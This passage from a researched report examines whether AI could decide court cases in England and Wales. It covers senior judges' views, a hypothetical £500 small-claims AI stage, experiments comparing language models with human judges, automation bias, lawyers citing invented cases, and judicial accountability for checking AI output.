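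Vos puts more weight on the individual's choice. In Edinburgh he said that people should give up a human decision only "with their eyes open", after fully informed consent, a careful debate and new legislation. His reason was that a final judicial decision is a person's last chance to assert their rights. The government might use AI to decide the size of someone's pension, for instance, but that person needs somewhere to challenge the result. In February he had said that human judges "must be central to final justice decisions affecting people's lives", according to the New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026). Reporting on the same lecture in *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes*, So (2026) wrote that Vos thought AI could overtake human judges as people's first choice for minor disputes, which is compatible with his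 other remarks if the machine's decision isn't final.

By August he thought people would quite likely come to accept machine-enabled resolution of small disputes at first instance, for economic reasons. He did not propose a detailed scheme. He asked whether the law should keep a final appeal to a human judge in every case, but left the question open. In Edinburgh, however, he had said that human judges would "surely" still be needed for final appeals about basic rights.

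| Speaker | Could AI decide cases? | Condition or main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Briggs | Perhaps small ones | The public should decide, and the courts must be open about what AI does |
| Sumption | No | Judging needs empathy, and people accept human decisions more readily |
| Vos | Yes, in some fields | Both parties consent, Parliament legislates, and humans decide final appeals about basic rights |
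| Birss | He has hinted that writing whole judgments would go too far | A judge should use AI to check finished work |

The judges broadly agree about serious cases but differ much more about small ones, where delay is hard to justify and the arguments for a human judge are weakest.

### A £500 claim, decided by a judge or by software

Suppose a woman buys a washing machine for £500. It breaks down after four months, the shop repairs it, and it breaks down again within a fortnight. The shop refuses a refund, saying she has been overloading the drum. If a fault appears in the first six months, consumer law generally presumes that it was there from the start unless the shop can show otherwise. The case therefore depends on the shop's evidence of overloading, a one-page report from its engineer.

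Under the present system she pays court fees of roughly £100, which she will get back if she wins. If she and the shop can't settle, she may wait most of a year for a hearing that lasts an hour or two. Meanwhile, she has to buy another washing machine or use a launderette. The shop knows this, and knows that many customers in her position give up.

Suppose Parliament has created an AI stage for claims like hers. She uploads her receipt, photographs and her account of what happened, and the shop uploads the engineer's report. The next day the software issues an order for a refund, with an explanation that the report describes a worn bearing but gives no reason to blame overloading. Either side has 28 days to ask for a human judge, who will hear the case afresh.

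Most of the arguments for a human judge have little force here. The case doesn't call for mercy and won't develop the law. The reasons are short enough for both sides to check against the engineer's report, so it matters less how the software reached them. A judge can correct a mistake, which removes most of the worry about accountability. If she swore that she never overloaded the machine and the engineer swore that she must have, credibility could matter and a hearing with questions would be useful. Independence still matters. If she had bought the machine from Amazon and the court's software ran on an Amazon model, she would have good reason to complain, even with only £500 at stake.

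The right to a human judge has to work in practice. An ordinary appeal from a small claim would be too narrow after a decision no human had made, because it needs permission and the appellant must show that the decision was wrong or the procedure seriously unfair. A full rehearing is better, and the judge should reach a view before seeing the software's answer. The order should also wait until the 28 days are over, because bailiffs might otherwise enforce it before a judge has heard the case.

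A rehearing on demand creates a different problem, because the shop could ask for one every time. It has staff to fill in the form and loses nothing by waiting, while the customer would be back in the queue she had hoped to avoid. The court could require a losing business to pay it the £500 before the rehearing, so that the business can't profit from the delay. A large fee for seeing a judge would also discourage time-wasting, but it would deter poor people most.

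The gain for the court depends on how many people use the right. If 100 such claims reach the hearing stage today, and one loser in five asked for a judge, the court would need only 20 hearings. But quick decisions would attract more claims. With 500 claims and the same proportion of challenges, the court would be back to 100 hearings and its old queue. This would still be an improvement, since 400 people would get an answer in days, and many of them would never have sued under the present system. But the courts would still need judges, and ministers who hoped to save money might be as disappointed as Sumption expects.

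Under Vos's condition, both sides must consent to the AI stage, so the shop in this example could refuse and keep the benefit of the delay. One answer is to let the customer choose and bind the shop to her choice, as long as the shop can still have its rehearing. That would depart from Vos's condition, but the condition is mainly meant to protect people from losing access to a human decision against their will, and neither side would lose it.

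The sum claimed is not a safe guide to what is at stake. Suppose instead that the shop sues the woman for £500 in missed instalments. If she loses and doesn't pay within a month, the judgment normally stays on a public register for six years and may stop her getting a mortgage or a phone contract. She is also more likely than the shop to miss an email about the 28 days. If the £500 were unpaid rent and her landlord wanted the flat back, the case would be about her home, and Briggs thinks people want a human judge for such cases. It would be sensible to begin with claims by consumers against businesses and leave out claims against individuals until there was evidence about who asks for a judge and who gives up.

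There is a good case in principle for trying an AI stage in disputes like the one over the washing machine, if the software proves accurate enough and a rehearing is easy to get. The position statement would not allow this, and the woman would have to wait for her hearing, because the limits that Scottish Legal News reported have no exception for small claims.

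## What experiments show about AI deciding cases

An AI stage for small claims would make sense only if the software decided them accurately enough. Researchers have mostly tested this by giving language models written cases, including some that human judges had decided in earlier experiments. When the law is clear, the best models now make fewer mistakes than judges. The results are less reassuring for close cases, where a model's decision may depend on how well each side argues.

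### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The question was whether to uphold a lower court's conviction of the defendant for war crimes. The material came from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the study that Claude wrote and the researchers lightly edited.

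The experiment varied whether precedent supported or went against the lower court's decision, and whether the case papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically. Only the precedent should have affected the appeal. Each judge decided one of the four resulting versions of the case.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy for the defendant but not with precedent, while the students followed precedent and were not noticeably affected by sympathy. GPT-4o behaved like the students. Posner and Saran reworded their instructions in several ways to make it decide more like a judge, but none worked.

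According to Tech.co's news report *Study*, GPT-4o followed precedent in more than 90% of cases and the students in 85%, while a sympathetic defendant swayed the judges 65% of the time. The last figure is hard to interpret because each judge saw only one version of the case, so we can't know how they would have decided another. There were also only about eight judges for each version, so two or three different votes could have changed the results noticeably.

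### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The second comparison used a more ordinary case, a dispute over a car accident. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide it, which required working out whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Some judges had to use a firm rule that chose the state where the accident happened, while others had to use a flexible standard that chose the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The experimenters also varied where the accident happened and which side was more sympathetic.

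Critics of the flexible standard had predicted that it would allow biased decisions, according to the experimenters' own summary in Lutzi's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2023). Klerman and Spamann found no sign that sympathy affected the judges, unlike in the war crimes case, but they also found at best weak evidence that the law did. The experiment had only seven or eight judges for each of its eight versions and could easily have missed a small effect, though it is still a little alarming that the law didn't have a large one.

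In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described how AI models decided the same dispute. He said they applied the law consistently and made no mistakes, whereas the judges had been inconsistent and had sometimes made factual or legal errors. *Silicon Formalism*, the paper behind this part of the lecture, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025, followed the law every time, under both the rule and the standard.

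This result is impressive, but it comes from one legal question with a few variations. Running a model on it a hundred times is more like asking one judge a hundred times than asking a hundred judges. The original experiment was published in 2022, so it may have been in GPT-5's training data. The judges were also at a disadvantage, because federal judges normally have law clerks to research this kind of point.

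### Whether judges should follow rules so strictly

*Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the expected answer as an error, but it accepts that judges applying a flexible standard may have been using the discretion that the standard allows. On that view, a model that always gives the textbook answer fails to exercise discretion, which is part of a judge's job.

Posner calls the models formalists, meaning that they follow legal rules strictly and ignore wider considerations such as fairness. He pointed out in his lecture that law students do this too, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks the models may behave this way because they learn from published judgments, which give what he calls the "official story" of how the law led to the result. If sympathy for a defendant changed a judge's decision, the judge is unlikely to mention it in the judgment.

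Strictness is mostly an advantage in a claim about a faulty washing machine, since the customer shouldn't lose because the judge feels sorry for a struggling shopkeeper. It is more worrying in sentencing, where the law expects judges to consider an offender's age, remorse and family.

The war crimes experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o would ignore these things. The sympathetic details were legally irrelevant, so a good judge would have ignored them too. To test whether a model can show something like mercy, researchers would have to give it a case in which the law allows mercy and decide how much was right. People who want judges to bend rules in hard cases will probably see Posner's results as a reason to keep human judges, though the results may make change more appealing to anyone who has lost a case because a judge disliked them.

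### Consistency and bias

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* describes an experiment in which 123 retired judges sentenced offenders in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The researchers asked versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude to sentence the same offenders, using several styles of prompt. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'.

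That would make sentences more consistent, but it wouldn't make them right. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, which is a reasonable benchmark but may itself be too harsh or too lenient. A model could also be perfectly consistent while adding six months to every defendant's sentence.

Consistency doesn't rule out bias either. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, by Sun, Zappala and colleagues, repeated a 2023 experiment on mock jurors with three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). It tested how the models responded to factors such as the number of allegations and the defendant's race and social status. The cases concerned sexual assault, according to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*. The models varied less at random than human jurors and had a higher threshold for convicting, but they showed similar psychological biases.

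Models are also less consistent on hard questions than Posner's results might suggest. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, two American researchers, repeatedly asked models from 2024 who should win in cases based on real appeals that had divided the judges. The models sometimes gave different answers to the same question, even on settings meant to remove randomness. This does not necessarily make them worse than human judges, who had disagreed about the same appeals. But a court could not promise to treat like cases alike if the same case might get a different result when the model was asked again.

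Models from different companies can disagree even more. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models gave advice 158,388 times on whether to break a contract. In each case, a more profitable deal had come along and the other side could be fully compensated. In the basic version of the test, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1, released within days of GPT-5 in August 2025, did so 3.9% of the time.

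The models were advising a party, not deciding a case, and lawyers could defend either answer. Two models that give different advice about whether to keep a promise might still award the same damages once someone has broken it. But a court that bought an AI judge might unknowingly adopt a particular approach to contracts. This strengthens the argument about independence from the system's builder, even if the builder doesn't intend to influence anyone.

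### English appeals and persuasive advocates

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested models on 15 appeals in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. The English cases were the Court of Appeal's five most recent split decisions before October 2025. Competent judges had taken both sides in every case, so there was no agreed right answer to compare the models with. The researchers instead measured how much the result depended on who wrote the arguments.

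GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, each writing arguments for both sides of every case. The researchers then tested 20 "judges", which were different models or the same model with more or less time to reason. Each judge read the facts, the main legal question and one argument from each side, and had to decide as a court in that country would. The judges made about 24,000 decisions in all.

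The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so if the quality of the argument made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time against any other. They defined a judge's persuadability as how far its decisions departed from that even split. For two advocates, this is |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the number of wins for each and *n* is the number of contests. If one advocate won 75 contests out of 100 and the other won 25, persuadability would be 50/200, or 0.25. The highest score is 0.5, when the same advocate always won.

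Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The table shows win rates calculated from six judges' persuadability scores in the version of the test where the advocates did not know what the real lawyers had argued.

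| AI judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Win rate in the most one-sided pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 61% | 67% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 70% | 85% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% |

A low score can mean that an AI judge resisted clever arguments because it thought carefully about the law, or because it couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones. Suttle and Lillis found evidence for the second explanation in at least some models. GPT-5 nano is a small model and had hardly any time to reason, so its low score may not reflect good judgment.

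In another version of the test, the advocates received a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed the best points, this should have helped them catch up. It made little difference to most judges' decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, still favoured the stronger advocate about 61% of the time. So the way an advocate presented a point seems to have mattered, as well as the point itself.

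No human judges took part, so the experiment can't show whether the models are more easily persuaded than people. Good barristers presumably win more than their share of close cases too, and clients pay them on that assumption. The appeals were also unusually difficult, and the quality of the argument should matter much less when a shop has plainly sold a broken washing machine. But in a close case, a litigant with a weak chatbot could be at a real disadvantage against a company with a better one.

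The researchers also noticed that an AI judge occasionally gave reasons that seemed to favour one side and then named the other as the winner. In those cases they counted the named winner as the decision. A litigant who received such a decision would at least have an obvious ground of appeal. The mismatch also supports the worry, which Posner shares, that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

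### An exam for Polish judges

Choosing a winner is only part of a judge's work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. On average, 72% of what they wrote was factually correct, but their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time.

The examining committee noticed that the best models, especially OpenAI's GPT-4.1, wrote documents that looked like real judicial decisions. A non-expert could have mistaken some of them for professional work. This is a serious problem for a small-claims court, where a litigant without a lawyer might be misled.

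GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, before GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and models have improved a lot since, so the exam scores are a poor guide to how a model would do at the end of 2026. They still show why a court shouldn't judge an AI system by how professional its decisions look.

### Public acceptance

A study of tribunal hearings gives some support to Lord Sumption's prediction that people will resist decisions by machines. In the study, 58% of participants agreed that the process was fair when no AI was involved, compared with 22% when AI was used, according to Legal Futures' *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (2026). The share who strongly agreed that the judge could make an informed decision fell from 33% to 7.5% when AI summarised the bundle of documents.

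These are very large differences, given that the AI was not deciding the case. The English judiciary has piloted AI for summarising documents, and its position statement allows this use. If the results are typical, keeping a human judge will not be enough to maintain the public's confidence. But Legal Futures doesn't give the sample size or explain how the study worked, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the exact figures.

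The figures come from *Artificial intelligence and justice*, a July 2026 review of the evidence by Holli Sargeant, a Cambridge academic. She concluded that experiments like this offer useful early insight but can't replace evidence from people with real cases. She found no study of how an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system had affected the people whose cases went through it.

Explaining the AI seems to help. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, describes an experiment by researchers in Dublin with 859 UK adults. Participants imagined losing a case that a judge or court had decided with AI assistance. One group heard how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

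| Measure, on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Confidence rose from well below the middle of the scale to slightly above it. The researchers found that explanations worked mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. But emotional trust stayed below the midpoint, and people were still more inclined to appeal than not. The press release reports no comparison with a case decided without AI, and most people who lose in court are unhappy whoever decides the case.

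An explanation made people less likely to appeal, so if an AI small-claims system explained its wrong decisions convincingly, some people who ought to ask for a human judge would not. A low number of appeals would then look like public satisfaction, even though it was partly due to the convincing explanations.

Public attitudes also vary. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice policy brief* (2026) cites some international evidence suggesting that groups who already distrust the justice system see AI as a chance to make it fairer. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports concerns about privacy and trust, but also that half of Britons use AI every week, which suggests that worries about AI don't necessarily stop people from using it. This is weak evidence about attitudes to AI in courts, because choosing to use a chatbot is very different from having one decide whether you owe £5,000.

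### How far the results answer the objections

The experiments on deciding cases used written material, which is a reasonable way to test whether a model can apply the law but leaves out much of what happens at a trial. In the case of the cyclist and the driver, an experimenter could write that the traffic light was red, and a model could then apply the law correctly. A real judge would first have to decide what colour the light was, perhaps by asking the driver why she hadn't mentioned being late until page 22 of her statement. An experiment that rewards the right legal answer doesn't test whether a model would ask such a question.

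The results make it hard to argue that software is too unreliable to apply clear legal rules, especially in small claims decided on documents, where the facts are agreed or easy to establish. They don't settle the question, because they concern a car accident in Nebraska rather than an English consumer dispute. A better test would give a model several hundred old small claims, with the original papers, and ask experienced district judges to assess its decisions alongside the real ones without knowing which were which.

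The experiments barely address the objections about accountability and developing the law. Even if GPT-5 got every answer right, it would have sworn no oath and have no authority to change the law. Suttle and Lillis showed that models can pick a side when senior judges disagree, but not that anyone should accept their choice. Posner has evidence that the models are accurate, but he would still want a human to decide a case so close that a coin toss might as well settle it, "so we can argue about it".

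The objection about public acceptance has some support, but the surveys test it only indirectly. It would be more useful to ask people with a £500 claim whether they would rather have a decision from software tomorrow, with a right to see a judge, or wait most of a year for a judge.

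## What it means for a judge to review and answer for AI output

The experiments mostly compare AI with judges, but under the position statement judges work with AI, so a lot depends on how well the judge checks its output. The rule Rose quotes requires every output to be reviewed, verified and approved, and each of these steps takes a different kind of work.

### Reviewing, verifying and approving

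In ordinary usage, reviewing an output means reading it critically with the case in mind. Verifying it means comparing it with a source, such as a recording or a witness statement. Approving it means deciding it is good enough for a particular use and taking responsibility for that decision. A judge who reads a chronology carefully but never opens the source documents has reviewed it without verifying it, and one who clicks "accept" without reading it has only approved it.

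| AI output | Review | Verify | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript of a hearing | Read it for passages that make no sense | Listen to the recording | Accept it as a record to work from |
| Summary of 500 pages | Read it for gaps and slanted wording | Compare each statement with the pages, and search the pages for what is missing | Decide how far to rely on it |
| Redacted judgment | Read it as a curious neighbour would | Check each name and detail against the original, and make sure the hidden text is gone from the file | Release it to the public |

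A transcript is easy to review, but verifying it means listening to the recording, which takes five hours for a five-hour hearing. The mistakes that matter most, such as a missing "not", often leave a sensible sentence, so a judge can't catch them by reading the transcript alone. A redacted judgment is much shorter, but a mistake in it is harder to undo. If a black box covers a child's name but the name is still in the file, anyone can copy it out, and the court can't make people forget it.

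The summary is the hardest of the three to review because it may leave something out. The rule requires the judge to verify every output, but it is unclear from the quoted wording whether that means every sentence. A sensible reading would be that the judge must fully verify anything the decision relies on and can check the rest more lightly. That would make the rule workable but would let some errors through.

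### How many errors survive a careful check

Suppose an AI summary makes 20 statements that matter to the case, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about 33% of such summaries would contain at least one error.

If the judge catches 80% of the errors, each statement has a 0.4% chance of being wrong after the check, and a 20-statement summary has about an 8% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.996²⁰). A judge who approved 200 summaries a year would rely on about 15 faulty ones. The table uses the same assumed 2% error rate and varies the other figures.

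| Share of errors the judge catches | Faulty summaries, 20 statements | Faulty summaries, 100 statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 87% |
| 50% | 18% | 63% |
| 80% | 8% | 33% |
| 95% | 2% | 10% |

A summary of 100 statements that has been checked fairly well is as likely to contain an error as an unchecked summary of 20. In practice, errors may cluster in the same difficult documents, and many would not affect the result. Human assistants also make mistakes. But the example covers only false statements, not omissions.

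Better software would help, but perhaps less than expected, because people are bad at spotting rare things. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for an object missed it about 7% of the time when half the images contained one, but about 30% of the time when only one in 100 did. If the error rate in the 20-statement summary fell to 0.5% and the judge, less alert as a result, caught only half the errors, about 5% of summaries would still be faulty, down from 8%. If the judge stayed as alert as before, only 2% would be.

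A judge who wanted to catch nearly every error in an AI summary would have to read the source as carefully as if there were no summary. At two minutes a page, 500 pages take nearly 17 hours. The October 2025 guidance requires judges to read the documents in any case.

### When checking takes longer than doing the work

Yuvaraj (2025) argues similarly in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the more lawyers use generative AI, the more output they have to verify by hand, so the net value to them is often negligible. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the argument doesn't rest on new evidence. The objection is fair, and experiments suggest that the paradox applies only to some tasks.

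*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 206 law students worked through legal complaints with either AI summaries or AI highlighting of the original text. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. This is awkward for the English judiciary, which has put summaries near the top of its list of useful tasks since 2023. Highlighting may work better because it directs the reader to the source, whereas a summary adds a second document to check.

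Worledge and colleagues tested a tool built on the same idea. The Los Angeles court handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment on debts, and its lawyers spend about four minutes checking each one against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused. For each requirement, their tool, which runs on GPT-4.1, recommends a finding on whether the creditor has met it and links the recommendation to a highlighted quotation or table in the court file.

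The researchers then gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and had each review 12 real case files, spending up to ten minutes on each file. They randomly chose which students got the tool. Averaged across the requirements, students with the tool were right about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those without it. They also took 26% less time. They saved the most time where they would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment.

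AI saves time when checking an answer is quicker than finding it. A judge can confirm in seconds that the homeowner in the kitchen dispute complained on 3 May if the AI tool links to his email. To confirm that he never complained before June, the judge has to look through all the evidence.

Judges can learn to choose tasks whose output is easier to check. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One group received a chatbot called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and the third received only the general course. The JudgeGPT training shifted judges' use of the chatbot away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hard to verify, and towards improving and summarising text. It consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures and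 some practical assignments, a modest amount for a court system to provide.

### Automation bias

The 80% catch rate in the example may be optimistic because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output that one should have rejected after checking it. Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges*, which offers guidance for American judges, warns about automation bias and the related habit of accepting an AI answer because it fits what one already believes. The English AI guidance tells judges to check AI output but doesn't explain why people who mean to check so often fail to.

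The Los Angeles experiment is probably the closest to a judge's work. Students with the tool caught most of its mistakes. But for most requirements, they accepted a wrong recommendation in a few cases that students without the tool had got right. These losses were smaller than the gains from accepting good recommendations.

The tool was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements. On average, it scored about 93% on its own and 94% with a student reviewing its output. On one requirement, whether the creditor had asked for more than the original claim, the tool alone scored 93% and the students using it scored 91%. The reviewers corrected many of the tool's errors but also overruled it when it was right. Court staff with months of experience might do better, although they would also have less time. A review can improve an output only if the reviewer has information the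 software lacks, or at least makes different mistakes.

People may also correct a machine less readily than they would a colleague. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review students' work that came with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as a person's for some experts and as an AI's for others. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right one if they thought AI had produced it. When it was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. If judges behaved the same way, the errors they left uncorrected would tend to be those that hurt the person being judged, though marking students' work is very different from sentencing someone.

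Judges are not immune to this influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists several studies that found anchoring in judges, whose decisions were pulled towards a number they had already seen. Judges can also err by disregarding a computer's output. The law professor Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky judges, after being required to consult computer-generated risk scores when setting bail, gradually returned to their old habits. A judge can ignore a risk score, but a well-written summary may shape the judge's view of the case before there is anything to disagree with.

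Public opinion probably won't put much pressure on judges to check AI output thoroughly. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 people rated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, the gap disappeared overall, even if the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. A court could therefore gain most of the public confidence that comes from human review with only cursory checks.

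### Lawyers who cited invented cases

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited invented authorities to judges. In the first, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless man suing Haringey Council. She denied using generative AI, but the court thought she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it. In the second, a businessman was suing a Qatari bank for about £89 million, and 18 of the 45 citations in his side's documents were to cases that did not exist. He had done the research himself with AI and other tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

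The court referred the lawyers to their regulators, decided not to begin contempt proceedings, and warned that others might be treated less leniently. *Ayinde* is about lawyers' duties and sets no rule for judges. But checking that a case exists is about the easiest verification in law and takes a minute or two. If trained professionals skip it, it would be optimistic to assume that a busy judge will always check a summary against the 500 pages it covers.

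*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs before filing them because court penalties for skipping the check outweigh the effort of doing it. That may be true of most lawyers, but sanctions have not stopped the problem. By late October, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). The count doesn't measure what proportion of lawyers check properly, and some of its growth may come from judges getting better at spotting fakes.

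The Upper Tribunal has tried to make checking harder to forget by amending a claim form. According to Chambers' *When is AI use acceptable for legal matters*, the form now requires a confirmation from legal representatives, backed by a statement of truth. Judges do not sign an equivalent form when they approve an AI summary.

### Judges who released faulty opinions

Two American federal judges made similar mistakes in the summer of 2025. Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in an order that named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. Julien Neals in New Jersey issued an opinion in a shareholders' lawsuit against a drug company that contained made-up quotations and got the results of earlier cases wrong. In both cases lawyers pointed out the errors and the judge withdrew the document.

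In October 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether AI was responsible, and they said it was. One of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. A law student working for Neals had used ChatGPT for research, which Neals said was against his policy. Each judge said his draft had gone out before the usual checks. Wingate now requires a second person to review every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

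The position statement's rule would have forbidden both releases, as the judges' own procedures more or less did. Each document went out under the judge's name, which is a kind of approval, but the judge had not first reviewed and verified it. Neither judge had typed the prompt, and Neals did not know that anyone had used AI. An English judge can't verify AI output without knowing that it came from AI, so the rule depends on clerks and assistants telling the judge what they have used.

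According to Kyla Lee, the judge in the Quebec case that led to the province's guidelines had used AI to write the judgment. This failure is different because the judge, not an assistant, trusted the software.

### Lord Sales on training people to check

Human review also depends on people with the skill to do it. In a speech that Hilborne reported on 24 November 2026, Lord Sales argued that AI may destroy the skill needed to supervise it. Junior lawyers learn judgement by reading 50 cases to find the few that matter, and by having a senior colleague criticise their drafts in detail. If AI does this work, a firm may become more productive this year while "quietly failing to generate" skilled lawyers for the next ten years.

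He sees the same danger for judges, whose critical faculties "will atrophy" if machines do their research, analysis and writing. Courts would then insist that a human check every AI-generated judgment while removing the training that enables people to do so. He proposes protecting parts of legal education and professional development in which people must research, draft and reason without AI, and perhaps doing the same in judicial training. Firms might also have to invest much more in the smaller "expert cadre" he predicts.

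Sales suggested that AI might make first decisions in areas such as planning or welfare, subject to review by a human court, and that low-value civil disputes might also suit experiments. If courts took up that idea, even more would depend on the reviewers.

Some evidence from medicine supports his worry. A 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland found that after their clinics introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies, their detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28% to 22%. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the fall, but the fall is large for people who had already learned the skill. Sales worries mainly about people who would never learn it.

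The Los Angeles experiment suggests, by contrast, that reviewing simpler work takes little experience. Law students who were new to debt cases became useful reviewers after little more than an hour of training, because they had a list of requirements and a link to the evidence for each one. Experience matters more for noticing what is missing than for confirming a date. A lawyer who has prepared several building disputes will wonder why a summary mentions no inspection of the worktops, while one who has only ever read summaries may not.

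His proposal therefore seems right for the harder kind of checking, but training without AI wouldn't be enough. Reviewers also need to know how these systems typically go wrong, and the Pakistani course taught judges this by having them use one.

Paying for the training is harder, because each firm would bear the cost of teaching juniors the slow way and a rival could then hire them. English judges mostly come from practice, so the judiciary depends on choices that firms and barristers' chambers make many years before lawyers apply to be judges. The Judicial College can teach new judges to check AI output, but it can't easily give them the experience they missed as junior lawyers.

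### When nobody notices the mistake

Making the judge "fully accountable" may lead the judge to check AI output more carefully, and it makes clear whom to hold responsible if the check fails. It does not correct the error, which somebody must notice before it can be put right.

| Route in a civil case | What it can put right | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correction under the slip rule | An accidental slip, such as £80,000 typed for £8,000 | None |
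| Appeal | A wrong decision, or one made unjust by a serious irregularity | 21 days |
| Conduct complaint | The judge's behaviour, but not the result | Three months |

Some errors are easy for the parties to notice. In larger cases judges often send the lawyers a draft judgment in confidence before handing it down, and the lawyers can point out a wrong date or an unfamiliar authority. If the judgment in the kitchen dispute cited an invented case, the losing side's lawyer would probably look it up, as the lawyers in Mississippi and New Jersey did. The homeowner would also know if the judgment misquoted his email.

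An omission is much harder to detect. Suppose the builder had admitted in a text message that he used the wrong adhesive, the summary left this out, and the judge skimmed past the message in the bundle. Judges do not have to discuss every piece of evidence, so if the judgment doesn't mention the message, the homeowner can't tell whether the judge considered it unimportant or never took it in. He would have three weeks to decide whether to pay for an appeal in an £8,000 case, without knowing that software was involved.

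A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that judges are checking well. In Mehmood and colleagues' experiment, courts with more judges trained on JudgeGPT resolved more cases, about 6% more for a district with typical exposure, and the rate of appeals fell very slightly. This is encouraging, since rushed or careless decisions ought to provoke more appeals. But the figures cover only the first level of appeal, to another judge in the same court, and it may take years to learn how many decisions higher courts reverse. The researchers also found no decline in the quality of written judgments, but a well-written judgment can still contain an error that the parties don't know about and so can't appeal.

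Full accountability can also be unfair to the judge. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A district judge with ten small claims in a day and an AI summary of each could end up in that position. HMCTS may expect the summaries to speed up the list, while the judge can verify them properly only by slowing it down. The judge would then be accountable for skipping checks largely because of the timetable, so the rule on review is realistic only if judges have time to follow it.

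Accountability works best as an incentive when mistakes are likely to be discovered. A judge who never checks anything may be lucky and face no complaint, while a careful judge who misses one invented case may end up in the newspapers. The judiciary could reduce the role of luck by having someone compare a random sample of approved summaries with the original documents each month. This would find errors in cases where no party had complained and give judges some idea of how many they were missing.

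## Which tools judges may use and what the technical conditions protect

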